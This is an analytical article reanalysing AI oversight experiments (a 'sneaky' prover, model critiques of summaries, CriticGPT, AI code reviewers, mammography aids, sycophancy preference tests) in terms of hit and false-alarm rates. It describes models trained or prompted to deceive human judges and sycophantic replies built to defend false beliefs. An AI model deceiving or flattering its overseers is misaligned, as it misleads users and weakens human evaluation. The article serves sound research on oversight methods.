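Only the sneaky prover's results indicate which of the two rates changed. Its training rewarded wrong solutions, and if nearly all the solutions shown to judges were wrong, the judges' falling accuracy means that F rose. This fits GPT-4's ratings, which found fewer bad steps in later solutions but still at least one serious flaw. There was no matching set of correct solutions, so the rise could reflect subtler mistakes or more lenient judges. The researchers warn that these figures come from a pilot study with design flaws.

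The same pilot tested a prover that was rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether it was right or wrong. This setup is the study's closest parallel to RLHF. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but if about half the solutions they saw were correct, equal rises in H and F would have left accuracy unchanged.

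## Model-written critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had a model argue against an answer, rather than for one as the adviser did in the consultancy experiments. They reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see the model's critiques, and that they found a deliberately planted flaw 50% more often. The critiques may have helped people tell good summaries from bad ones, or they may have made people more willing to object to any summary.

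### Eight suggested flaws per summary

Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as what happened to a character in a particular winter. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles of roughly 2,000 to 3,800 tokens. Every question had three summaries. OpenAI's model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a serious flaw that took time to spot. The contractor also wrote an "intended critique" describing the planted flaw.

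Six other contractors, called labelers, then worked on each question. Each saw one of the three summaries, with or without assistance, and none had read the text before. They had no time limit and were told to write as many different critiques as they could. Each critique had to make a single specific point. Labelers graded its severity from minor to critical and categorized it as coverage (something missing), accuracy, coherence or other. They also rated the whole summary from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect.

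Assisted labelers also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each to be. They could copy a critique into their own list with one click, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied. The model had to produce critiques even for perfect summaries, so labelers judging a sound summary also saw a list of alleged flaws.

### Counting flaws and measuring detection

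Assisted labelers criticised 78% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 4.9, while unassisted labelers criticised 54% and gave an average of 5.6. In an earlier trial, the number of critiques per summary rose from 0.74 ± 0.05 with no suggestions to 1.06 ± 0.07 with four and 1.31 ± 0.08 with eight (all margins here are one standard error). These results would occur if assistance made labelers better at spotting flaws, but also if it only made them more willing to object.

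Calculating a hit rate or false-alarm rate requires a fixed number of opportunities, which a count of flaws doesn't have. Radiologists have the same problem when they can mark any number of suspicious spots on a scan. *Extracolonic Findings*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on CT scans, plotted the share of real abnormalities that readers found against the average number of false marks per scan, which has no upper limit. Adding real and false marks together would give the highest score to whoever marked the most spots.

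This is a practical problem because minor critiques rose more than major or critical ones, and complaints about coverage rose more than complaints about accuracy. Any short summary leaves something out, so the number of omissions labelers report depends heavily on which ones they think are worth mentioning. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assisted critiques were nit-picky.

Their published examples include both useful and trivial objections, and each adds one to the count of flaws found. The unassisted labeler gave one honest summary a perfect 7, but the assisted labeler gave it a 5 because the characters worked at a golf course, not a "court". That looks like a real mistake the first labeler missed. The model's summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's duties also fell from 7 to 5. The assisted labeler's only complaint was that it didn't say the Treasury was the island's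 finance department, although the question had asked about the Treasury's responsibilities.

### The break-even point for planted flaws

The misleading summaries provide a proper detection rate because each had a known flaw, and their writers checked whether the labelers' critiques covered it. Unassisted labelers found the planted flaw 27 ± 5% of the time and assisted labelers 45 ± 5%. That is a 67% increase, compared with the paper's headline figure of 50%, but the margins are wide enough that the true increase could easily be 50%. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the two rates instead of a percentage increase. Judging from the standard errors, there were probably about 80 to 100 misleading summaries per condition, and the 18-point difference is about 2.5 standard errors if the two groups are independent.

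This is good evidence that detection rose, but it covers only the wrong outputs. If missing the planted flaw counts as approving the summary, F fell from 73% to 55%. H can't be calculated, because the experiment had no summaries known to be sound.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that detection of planted flaws rises from 40% to 60%, and that unassisted labelers object to 10% of sound summaries. F falls from 60% to 40%, so z(F) falls by 0.51. If sensitivity stays the same, z(H) must also fall by 0.51, from 1.28 to 0.77, which makes H 78%. So if objections to sound summaries rose from 10% to about 22%, greater strictness alone would explain the whole gain in detection.

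| Invented example | Planted flaws found | Sound summaries criticised | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without critiques** | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| **With critiques, no extra objections** | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| **With critiques, break-even** | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | −0.26 |
| **With critiques, many extra objections** | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

In the last row, labelers find 50% more planted flaws but are worse at telling sound summaries from flawed ones. The break-even point also depends on the equal-width assumption. If perceived correctness varied 1.5 times as much among sound summaries as among flawed ones, the break-even point would be about 17% instead of 22%.

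For the published rise from 27% to 45%, the break-even point is reached when assisted labelers object to 12% of sound summaries, if unassisted labelers object to 5%. It is 21% if unassisted labelers object to 10%, and 36% if they object to 20%. Such increases are plausible, since assistance raised the share of model summaries that labelers criticized by 24 points, though an unknown part of that rise came from real flaws.

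Several recent studies include sound items, and their results show why the missing row matters. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 language models would notice a false premise in a request for recommendations. The models caught 49% of the false premises, not much more than the assisted labelers' 45% of planted flaws. But *RPCBench* also gave the models a clean version of every request, and they wrongly objected to only 24 of 4,400. Those two rates give a d′ of about 2.5, so general suspicion can't explain the detections. In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which tested AI judgment of scientific work, asking for a recheck in the name of an authority recovered both missed errors but also produced speculative concerns about a case verified as sound.

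Assistance can even make people more lenient. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on eight sets of safety-related tasks, including deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Groups of three unassisted people correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That fell to 81.2% when a model offered candidate answers with reasons, and to 84.9% when a model split the task into parts and filled in most of them. Accuracy on safe plans rose in both cases, so H and F both went up. Without the size of the rise in H, we can't tell whether sensitivity also changed. The models proposed answers rather than listing flaws, so these results don't predict whether critiques would make people more or less lenient.

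*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion", where a "hit" is a corrected error. It recommends mixing in statements that are surprising but true.

### Do the validity ratings fill the gap?

Saunders and colleagues knew that labelers might be accepting bad critiques, so they asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge whether each critique was valid. The writers accepted 73% of unassisted critiques and 71% of assisted ones. With assistance, valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 ± 0.07 to 0.96 ± 0.09.

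The steady percentage suggests that the average critique got no worse, but it doesn't measure how often labelers raised false alarms. If the 0.62 valid critiques per summary from unassisted labelers were 73% of their total, they also wrote about 0.23 invalid ones per summary. The same calculation gives 0.39 for assisted labelers. Invalid critiques therefore rose by about 70%, almost exactly as much as detection of the planted flaw. The percentage would also have stayed steady if assisted labelers had simply written more critiques of every kind.

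These figures allow a rough guess at the missing row. If sound summaries attract invalid critiques at the same rates as misleading ones, and the critiques are scattered at random, labelers would object to about 20% of sound summaries without assistance and 32% with it. That large a shift toward strictness would have raised detection from 27% to about 40% without any gain in sensitivity. The actual rate was 45%, and the five-point difference is only one standard error.

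The guess could be wrong in either direction. A labeler told to list every possible critique may strain to find one for a sound summary, where no critique is valid. But labelers may also make careless complaints about an obviously bad summary that they would not make about a good one. The people judging validity had also written the summaries, which may have affected how they judged criticisms they hadn't planned for. The calculation treats any objection to a sound summary as equivalent to finding the planted flaw in a misleading one, although a labeler could miss that flaw and still reject the summary for another reason.

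The number of valid critiques rose by 0.34 per summary, but 0.18 of that came from planted flaws that labelers would otherwise have missed. Valid critiques that were new to the writers added only 0.06 (from 0.18 ± 0.05 to 0.24 ± 0.06), which is well within the noise. The remaining 0.10 may come from labelers making several points about the same planted flaw.

A better argument that assistance supplied real information is that it helped a labeler find an error that an unassisted labeler didn't report. A lower threshold for reporting flaws makes people report doubts they already have, but it can't make them notice something they missed. In one published example, the misleading summary was about Azerbaijan's government and had "judges" where the honest version had "police service". The unassisted labeler complained only about omissions, while the assisted labeler copied a model critique that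 identified the false statement. But a labeler who copied every suggestion would also have caught this error, and would have reported a great many imaginary flaws in sound summaries. Assistance can improve discrimination only if the model makes better criticisms of flawed summaries than of sound ones, or the labeler can tell which criticisms are valid.

Summaries that labelers judged flawless can't be treated as verified to be flawless. The researchers counted a summary as having no flaw if its labeler wrote no critique, so the label depends on the judgment being studied. Unassisted labelers wrote no critique for 46% of the model's summaries, and assisted labelers wrote none for 22%.

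Another experiment came closer to measuring discrimination directly. Before settling on critique-writing, the team had people compare summaries, and used the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the standard. A general readiness to object matters much less in a comparison, because it counts against both summaries. Critiques written by people significantly improved the comparisons. Critiques written by the model produced small improvements that were within the noise, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labeling. A former colleague discussed the paper in *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. He considered the planted flaws the cleanest test in the paper, but thought the clearest test would have been whether assistance made judgments of quality faster and more accurate.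 The published evidence therefore cannot separate better discrimination from greater strictness.

### What the released data could settle

Saunders and colleagues released the data from the assistance experiment, including the ratings, the labelers' critiques, the suggestions the labelers saw and the intended critiques. These data come close to supplying the missing row, because each misleading summary is paired with an honest one by the same writer on the same question. Some pairs differ by a single phrase or sentence.

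If the honest summaries are treated as the signal, the seven-point ratings would give six points on an ROC curve for each condition. The area under that curve (AUC) would rise if critiques improved discrimination and stay about the same if they only made labelers stricter. With 80 to 100 pairs and an AUC of around 0.75, only a change of about 0.1 or more would stand out clearly.

The paper prints ten sets of records that show how the comparison would work. Unassisted labelers gave the honest summaries an average rating of 5.4 and the misleading ones 3.5. With assistance, the averages were 4.9 and 3.2, so the gap narrowed slightly. The researchers chose only from sets in which every assisted labeler had used a model critique, which guaranteed an objection to every honest summary, so these averages are not evidence about the full data. The ratings are also noisy. One assisted labeler identified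 a planted flaw, called it critical, and still gave the summary a 7.

An honest summary may contain real mistakes, as the golf-course example suggests. Assisted labelers who found those mistakes would seem to object unfairly, and the AUC would understate any benefit of assistance. To correct for this, new readers could check the objections to honest summaries against the texts, without knowing which objections came from assisted labelers.

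Saunders and colleagues had already used these pairs to test their model. They tried to pick out the honest summary using either the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had flaws or its helpfulness score for the best critique it could write. The direct estimate was more accurate, however many critiques the model wrote. The researchers didn't publish the same comparison for people.

Nobody else appears to have published it either. *RL4F* (2023) used the team's separate collection of human critiques, which has no assisted and unassisted groups to compare. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed a different oversight experiment, by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In the transcripts for factual questions, people who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with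 the model, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model, which would raise accuracy even if they couldn't spot the model's mistakes.

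## Model-written critiques of computer code

OpenAI's experiment with summaries counted the flaws that people found, but it included no sound summaries, so it could not count false objections to them. Two years later, another OpenAI team recorded both real and invented problems in critiques of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. They report that it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. They also report that reviewers who used it wrote fuller critiques than reviewers working alone, and invented fewer problems than the model alone.

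### Planted bugs, and bugs people had already caught

The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code so that they would have programs with known faults. In one example, a contractor replaced code that builds several separate lists with code that repeats a single list, so that changing one changes them all. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, then checked that an existing critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this check, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The check also biases the comparison with people somewhat against the model, because the contractors preferred bugs that a similar model tended to miss.

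A second test set contained natural bugs, taken from programs that an earlier rater had scored low with a clear explanation. These bugs were easier for people to catch, since someone had already caught each one.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and typically spent about fifty minutes on a program. Some wrote their critiques from scratch. Others started with CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments; they often deleted comments and less often added any.

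Contractors from the same pool then compared four critiques of the same program at a time, without knowing who had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the known bug, whether it missed any other clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. They could see a description of the known bug throughout.

The charts show the catch rates and the rates of spurious problems without printed percentages, but the text gives their order:

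| Who wrote the critique | Real problems | Invented problems and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | Fewest planted bugs caught; least complete | Fewest |
| **People with CriticGPT** | About as complete as CriticGPT alone | More than people alone, fewer than CriticGPT |
| **CriticGPT alone** | Many more planted bugs caught than by people | More than either group of people |
| **ChatGPT, asked for a critique** | Many more planted bugs caught than by people | Most |

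The model caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. A greater readiness to object would produce the same pattern. McAleese and colleagues say the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter critiques, and less because of gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs. Nobody asked unassisted reviewers for longer lists of suspected problems, which would have shown how many more bugs they could catch by being less cautious.

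The effect of assistance is ambiguous in the same way. People with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but also included more spurious problems. Contractors preferred the assisted critiques 60.4% of the time, more than four standard errors above an even split. Their instructions were to reward accuracy and brevity as well as completeness, so this is reasonable evidence that the critiques became more useful. But the evidence comes entirely from faulty programs, where a longer list of objections is more likely to include a real problem.

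### The length setting as a cut-off

The paper is more informative about the model itself, because the researchers could make it object more or less. CriticGPT's usual critiques come from a search. The model has to quote a piece of the code and comment on it. The search samples four versions, keeps the two that score highest with a reward model trained on contractors' ratings, and makes the model continue each with another quotation. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, and the search selects the one with the highest value of

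**reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.**

The length setting, λ, is a bonus for each extra comment. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. They mostly used the third value.

Suppose adding one more comment to a critique would change its reward score by Δ. The search picks the longer version if Δ + λ is above zero, so it includes a comment that lowers the score by 0.3 when λ is 0.5 and leaves it out when λ is 0.2. This is a simplification, since the search chooses among whole critiques, but it shows that λ sets the cut-off for doubtful comments. Changing λ does not affect how well the reward model tells good comments from bad ones.

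Turning the setting up makes the critic stricter towards the code, so it catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones, like a rater moving along an ROC curve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes the search similarly, as a way to "balance how aggressively we look for problems in the code". The same trade-off appeared across the whole project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the bug, and models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

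Better training, unlike a longer list, can improve discrimination. On the natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search made fewer spurious claims than the production version of ChatGPT but could also be less complete, which might only reflect a different cut-off. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a more similar amount of training, it caught more of the bugs and a larger share of its claims were right. A change in cut-off would not normally improve both, so training on critiques probably made the model better at telling real bugs from imagined ones.

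### Whether teams beat the model's best trade-off

McAleese and colleagues plotted the completeness of critiques against the spurious problems in them, and drew a line through the best combinations the models reached at different length settings. They report that people working with CriticGPT got beyond this "frontier". If so, the team discriminated better than the model alone, because no value of λ would have given the model the same result.

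The reviewers' deletions plausibly explain why the critiques ended up above the frontier. Deleting comments at random would have removed real bugs along with false ones, and would probably have put the critiques below the frontier, since a lower λ at least drops the comments that the reward model scores lowest. The critiques could end up above it only if the reviewers were better than the reward model at choosing which comments to drop, or added good ones of their own.

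Contractors' overall preferences don't clearly support the claim, though. On the natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, and the team's 60.4% of the time, a difference of less than one standard error. If people had removed many false comments without losing any true ones, the team should have done better than the model, unless the contractors cared much more about completeness than accuracy.

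The method of counting invented problems may also favour the team. The contractors who deleted false comments came from the same pool as those who counted the remaining ones. A false claim about an obscure Python library that convinced the first contractor could easily convince the second, and so would not be counted as invented. The known bug's description helps a contractor check whether a critique found that bug, but is little use for checking the other comments. Contractors agreed much less on nitpicks and completeness than on whether a critique caught the known bug. The team may have been beyond the frontier, but the evidence for this rests on the less reliable ratings.

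### No verdicts on sound programs

The plot resembles an ROC curve, but d′ can't be calculated from it because every program in both test sets had a known bug. As with the planted flaws in summaries, the data provide information about F but not about H.

The experiment had no sound programs, and the invented problems that contractors recorded can't make up for that, because they too came from critiques of faulty programs. Such a critique can identify the real bug and also include an invented one, and a rater who rejects the program because of the invented bug still reaches the right verdict. False comments lead to wrong verdicts mainly when the program is sound.

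A closer analogue is the radiologists' plot of abnormalities found against false marks per scan. *Computer-aided diagnosis of breast microcalcifications based on dual-tree complex wavelet transform*, for example, reports a system that found 83% of abnormalities at 1.85 false marks per image. McAleese and colleagues instead plotted relative scores, calculated like chess players' Elo ratings. A critic rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons, but both could be catching most bugs or very few.

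One experiment, described in an appendix, did test whether people could recognise correct code. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running either, and some saw critiques of both. Because they were choosing between two solutions, a general readiness to object largely cancels out, as in the comparisons of summaries. The critiques raised accuracy slightly, but the difference was not significant.

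This was a hard test for the critic, which was an early version without the search. The solutions came from sampling ChatGPT many times on problems it could rarely solve, while the critic got one attempt at each critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance explains the result. The test is the paper's only direct measure of how well people tell right programs from wrong ones, and it found no clear benefit from critiques, though it doesn't show that they can't help.

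Another experiment came closer to testing sound outputs. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT raised a problem, they showed the answer and critique to another contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low 6% of the time.

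The critiques quadrupled detection if all these answers were flawed, but lowered H from 94% to 76%, a fall of 0.85 in z(H), if all were sound. Presumably some were flawed and some sound, but there was no independent gold standard for determining the proportion. The two groups also differ, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, which were probably worse than average.

OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs, but does not say how often. This frequency matters most when faulty programs are rare. Suppose 80% of programs are sound, and assistance leads raters to reject ten more of every 100 faulty programs but also 2.5 more of every 100 sound ones. Their overall error rate would not change. The paper shows that assisted reviewers write fuller critiques, but it is unknown whether they approve the right programs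 more often. The verdict for raters is "not separable".

### The same kind of help for radiologists

Radiologists have used this kind of assistance on a large scale, and researchers have measured both rates. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. US regulators approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets. In practice, the software put up to four marks on an average screening mammogram, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for every mark on a cancer.

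Records from 43 US facilities cover 429,345 screening mammograms between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted the software in that period. Afterwards, the share of cancers they detected rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which was not a significant change, while the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell significantly, from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed.

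Radiologists use "sensitivity" to mean the share of cancers detected, which is different from d′. To match the convention for AI outputs, the table treats a healthy mammogram as the correct output and clearing it as approval. H is then the share of healthy cases cleared, and F is the share of cancers missed. The values of d′ and c are new estimates. The other rows come from two experiments in which radiologists read the same mammograms with and without the software.

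| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven US facilities, before** | 90.2% | 19.6% | 2.15 | −0.22 |
| With the software | 87.2% | 16.0% | 2.13 | −0.07 |
| **19 radiologists, unaided** | 83.0% | 67.7% | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| With the software | 76.0% | 57.9% | 0.51 | −0.45 |
| **Seven breast-imaging specialists, unaided** | 70.8% | 18.9% | 1.43 | 0.17 |
| With the software | 73.3% | 15.7% | 1.63 | 0.19 |
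| **13 less specialised readers, unaided** | 73.3% | 24.6% | 1.31 | 0.03 |
| With the software | 69.6% | 22.1% | 1.28 | 0.13 |

At the seven facilities, radiologists became stricter, but their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue hardly changed. Only 156 women screened with the software turned out to have cancer, so the change in d′ has a standard error of about 0.14, and a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

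The AUC results are worse. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.919 without the software and 0.871 with it (p = 0.005), after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. If the bell curves were equally wide, that would be a fall in d′ of almost 0.4. But discrimination hardly changed at the point where radiologists decide whether to recall a woman. With the same adjustments, the software multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 1.46 and the odds of clearing a healthy woman by 0.68. The product of these is 0.99, which means almost no change in discrimination by that measure. The fall in AUC may come from other parts of the curve or from the statistical model used to fit it. Greater strictness is therefore well established here, but a loss of discrimination is less so.

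The 19 radiologists are an even clearer case of a pure criterion shift. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, they read 120 mammograms, including 31 that earlier readers had judged negative before a cancer appeared. With the software, they caught 42% of the cancers instead of 32%. But all 19 also recalled more women, and the share of healthy cases they recalled rose from 17% to 24%, so the results for the cancers alone would have made the software look better than it was.

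People who can recognise bad suggestions may benefit more from assistance. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, both specialists and less specialised readers detected more cancers when they used the software, but the specialists also cleared more healthy cases, while the less specialised readers cleared fewer. None of these changes was significant, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds for code, the same critique might help an experienced programmer better tell good code from bad but only make a novice more suspicious.

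*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reported a more favourable result from a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and recalled 3.9% of women, while two readers without it found 199 and recalled 3.4%. The software was therefore nearly as good as a second reader. The trial had no group with one unaided reader, so it doesn't show how much discrimination the software added.

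False marks are still a problem with newer AI. *Examining the effectiveness of a deep learning-based computer-aided breast cancer detection system* tested an aid for breast ultrasound that, used alone, flagged every case with cancer but also almost 98% of the cases without cancer, and made an average of 28 false marks per case. With a cut-off like that, any improvement in discrimination depends on how well the doctor dismisses false marks.

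### AI code review since 2025

CriticGPT is long out of date. Current AI reviewers can search a whole codebase and run the program, and companies use them in everyday work. Their developers usually report recall, the share of real bugs that the reviewer finds, and precision, the share of its comments that are right.

Unlike a false-alarm rate, precision depends on how common bugs are. At the US facilities that used the mammography software, 3.2% of the women radiologists recalled had cancer. If half of the women screened had had cancer, that figure would have been 87% with the same H and F.

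Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described the reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The developers could move its cut-off for reporting a problem with plain instructions, which ranged from reporting only the most critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Each instruction gave a different balance of recall and precision. GPT-5.1-Codex improved on GPT-5 in both recall and precision, which a change in instructions can't do, even though GPT-5 also had access to the codebase.

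Trębacz and colleagues also gave a formula for when a comment is worth making. In simplified notation, let P be the chance that it is right, S the cost saved if it is, V the cost of checking it and W the harm of a false alarm. The expected benefit is PS − V − (1 − P)W, so the reviewer should comment only if

**P > (V + W)/(S + W).**

With invented values of S = 10, V = 1 and W = 2, the reviewer should report a bug when it is more than 25% confident. If false alarms did no harm beyond the time spent checking them, the threshold would fall to 10%. The team therefore wanted one reviewer for automated checks in training, which can be over-sensitive, and another for commenting on people's work, which has to miss some bugs to keep their trust.

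The reviewer's record in use is better evidence of its precision than of how many bugs it misses. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. For code that Codex had written, the figure was 46%. The team measured recall on problems that people had already confirmed, and acknowledged that this test can't judge whether any new findings are correct. A small computing budget was enough to find a large share of those problems, and a bigger one mostly reduced false alarms. More computation therefore seems to improve discrimination, though the set again contains only code with known faults.

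Higher precision alone can be misleading, because a reviewer can raise it by commenting only when confident. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that experienced engineers judged fewer of GPT-5-Codex's comments to be wrong or unimportant. Without knowing how many bugs the model missed, we can't tell whether it improved or only became more selective.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* has the same gap. Engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, and the share of proposed code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. But engineers may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it as wrong, and the announcement gives no rate of missed bugs. At OpenAI, about half of the reviewer's comments led to no change. The two companies' figures may differ more because they counted differently than because one reviewer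 was better.

The code-review company Qodo tested two OpenAI models and found that GPT-5.6 caught about the same share of real problems as GPT-5.5 with fewer false positives, which again suggests better discrimination. Qodo has a commercial interest in code review, and its endorsement of GPT-5.6 appeared alongside a comment from OpenAI's head of startups, so it is not a neutral source.

Test design also remains a weakness. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes the company's public benchmark, which has 580 problems planted in 100 code changes, nearly six per change. Bugs are denser than in ordinary work, so precision will be higher. A competing benchmark from Greptile has one known bug in each of 50 changes and scores only whether the reviewer catches it, so unrelated false alarms don't affect the score.

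Programmers have noticed the same omission. In *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, Paf (2026) praised an AI reviewer called Sashiko for catching about half of a set of bugs that human reviewers of the Linux kernel had missed. iabervon (2026) replied that this was only "one direction of validation". Developers might change correct code in response to a mistaken review comment, so a reviewer that caught half the bugs could still leave the program worse.

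## Preference tests with sycophantic answers

The best-known test of whether people prefer flattering answers includes only users who are wrong, much as the experiments on AI code review included hardly any sound programs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed people two replies to a user with a false belief and asked which was better. One reply corrected the user, and the other was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with the belief. People usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The researchers concluded that human preferences are probably part of the reason AI assistants flatter their users.

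The choices fit that conclusion, but they are equally consistent with people having no preference for replies that agree with them and being unable to tell which reply was right.

### 266 false beliefs

The test used 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about bad science in dieting and wellness. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them with web searches. The user stated each misconception as a belief, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asked for a comment.

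The tests used three types of reply. The "baseline" correction was a single sentence written by a person, such as "I don't think that's right." The "helpful" correction was a paragraph explaining the mistake, and the sycophantic reply was a paragraph defending it. A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote both kinds of paragraph. For the sycophantic ones, the researchers told it to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements" and to keep the deception subtle. They generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model (another name for a reward model) scored highest. They don't describe any such selection for the corrections.

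People were therefore comparing the best of several thousand deliberately deceptive answers with a more ordinary correction. The method is reasonable for imitating a highly capable sycophant, which is what Sharma and colleagues wanted to do. But it can't show how often people would prefer the agreement that assistants produce when nobody has asked them to deceive.

The researchers grouped the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Both the preference model used to train Claude 2 and a group of crowd workers then judged the replies. The paper gives most of the results for individual levels only in charts.

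| Judge | Alternative to the sycophantic reply | How often the judge chose the sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 2 preference model** | One-sentence correction | 95% |
| **Claude 2 preference model** | Explained correction | Less than half the time overall, 45% at the hardest level |
| **Crowd workers, on average** | Explained correction | Less than half the time overall, over 35% at the hardest level |

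Five workers judged each pair, for 1,330 choices in all. The hardest level had about 33 misconceptions and 165 choices, so the standard error of the 35% figure is between four and eight percentage points, depending on how much workers agreed on each pair.

The eight difficulty levels are unevenly spaced. Claude 2 gave 76% of the misconceptions less than a 1% chance of being true, so it confidently rejected nearly everything in the first six levels. The method also sorts any statement that is actually true into the hardest levels, and the researchers acknowledge that a few may be true. One of the hardest "misconceptions" is that "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which many doctors would defend in some form. If a tenth of the statements at that level were true, and workers agreed with 90% of those, an overall agreement rate of 35% would mean a rate of only 29% for the false statements.

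The sycophantic replies flattered the users who held the beliefs, not the workers judging the replies. The workers could not look anything up, and they were instructed only to judge which reply was better, not which was true. A worker who picked the sycophantic reply may have already believed the claim or been persuaded by the argument. Others may have recognised the claim as false but found that reply better written, or liked that the assistant agreed with the user.

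### The missing true beliefs

The user's belief is false in every pair, so the share of sycophantic choices is a false-alarm rate, F, which can't separate sensitivity from leniency on its own. The hit rate would come from a second condition, in which the user's belief is true and one of the replies wrongly disputes it. For example, a user might say that the sun looks white from space, and raters would choose between a reply that agrees and a polished paragraph arguing that it looks yellow.

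H is then the share of cases in which a judge chooses agreement when the belief is true, and F is the share when it is false. Here are two invented judges who would get the same result in a test with only false beliefs:

| Invented judge | Chooses agreement, belief true (H) | Chooses agreement, belief false (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| **Second judge** | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

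The first judge is good at telling correct replies from incorrect ones but favors replies that agree with the user. The second doesn't favor agreement at all and chooses so many sycophantic replies because they can't reliably tell which replies are correct.

A preference for agreement still affects the result when judges compare two replies, because only one reply agrees with the user, whereas a general readiness to object applies to both and cancels out. Comparing the replies can also multiply d′ by √2, as in the comparison of two consultancies. If it does, the first judge's d′ of 1.53 would correspond to about 1.09 for single replies, and the second judge's 0.51 to about 0.36.

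The mirror condition would also show how much polishing the deceptive replies mattered. If the wrong reply is the polished one in both conditions, polish makes judges less likely to choose the agreeing reply when the belief is true and more likely to choose it when the belief is false. This lowers H and raises F, which is a loss of sensitivity, whereas a preference for agreement raises both.

The preference model's 95% is especially hard to interpret without the corresponding rate for true beliefs, because it could reflect a preference for agreement or for longer answers. The model was choosing between a full paragraph that agreed and a sentence such as "That seems wrong to me." If it also preferred agreement 95% of the time for true beliefs, d′ would be 0 and c would be −1.64, a very strong lean towards agreement. If its choices instead depended only on detail, and it chose a long, wrong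 rebuttal over a one-line "That's right" 95% of the time, H would be 5%, giving a d′ of −3.29 and a c of 0.

Two details make ignorance a more plausible explanation of the crowd workers' choices than a taste for agreement. The workers had no personal stake in the belief, and they chose the sycophantic reply more often when the misconception was harder. A constant liking for agreement should have had a similar effect at every level. However, workers who couldn't tell which reply was right may have fallen back on the agreeable one. That would also produce more sycophantic choices at the harder levels, so the human result doesn't separate the two explanations.

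Sharma and colleagues also made the preference model less sycophantic by placing a request for factual accuracy before the conversation. The request contained no facts about the topic, so it may have changed the model's bias towards agreement rather than its knowledge. It included instructions for the assistant to confirm accurate statements as well as correct inaccurate ones, but every statement in the test was inaccurate, so a preference model that had started to favour contradiction in general would have scored just as well.

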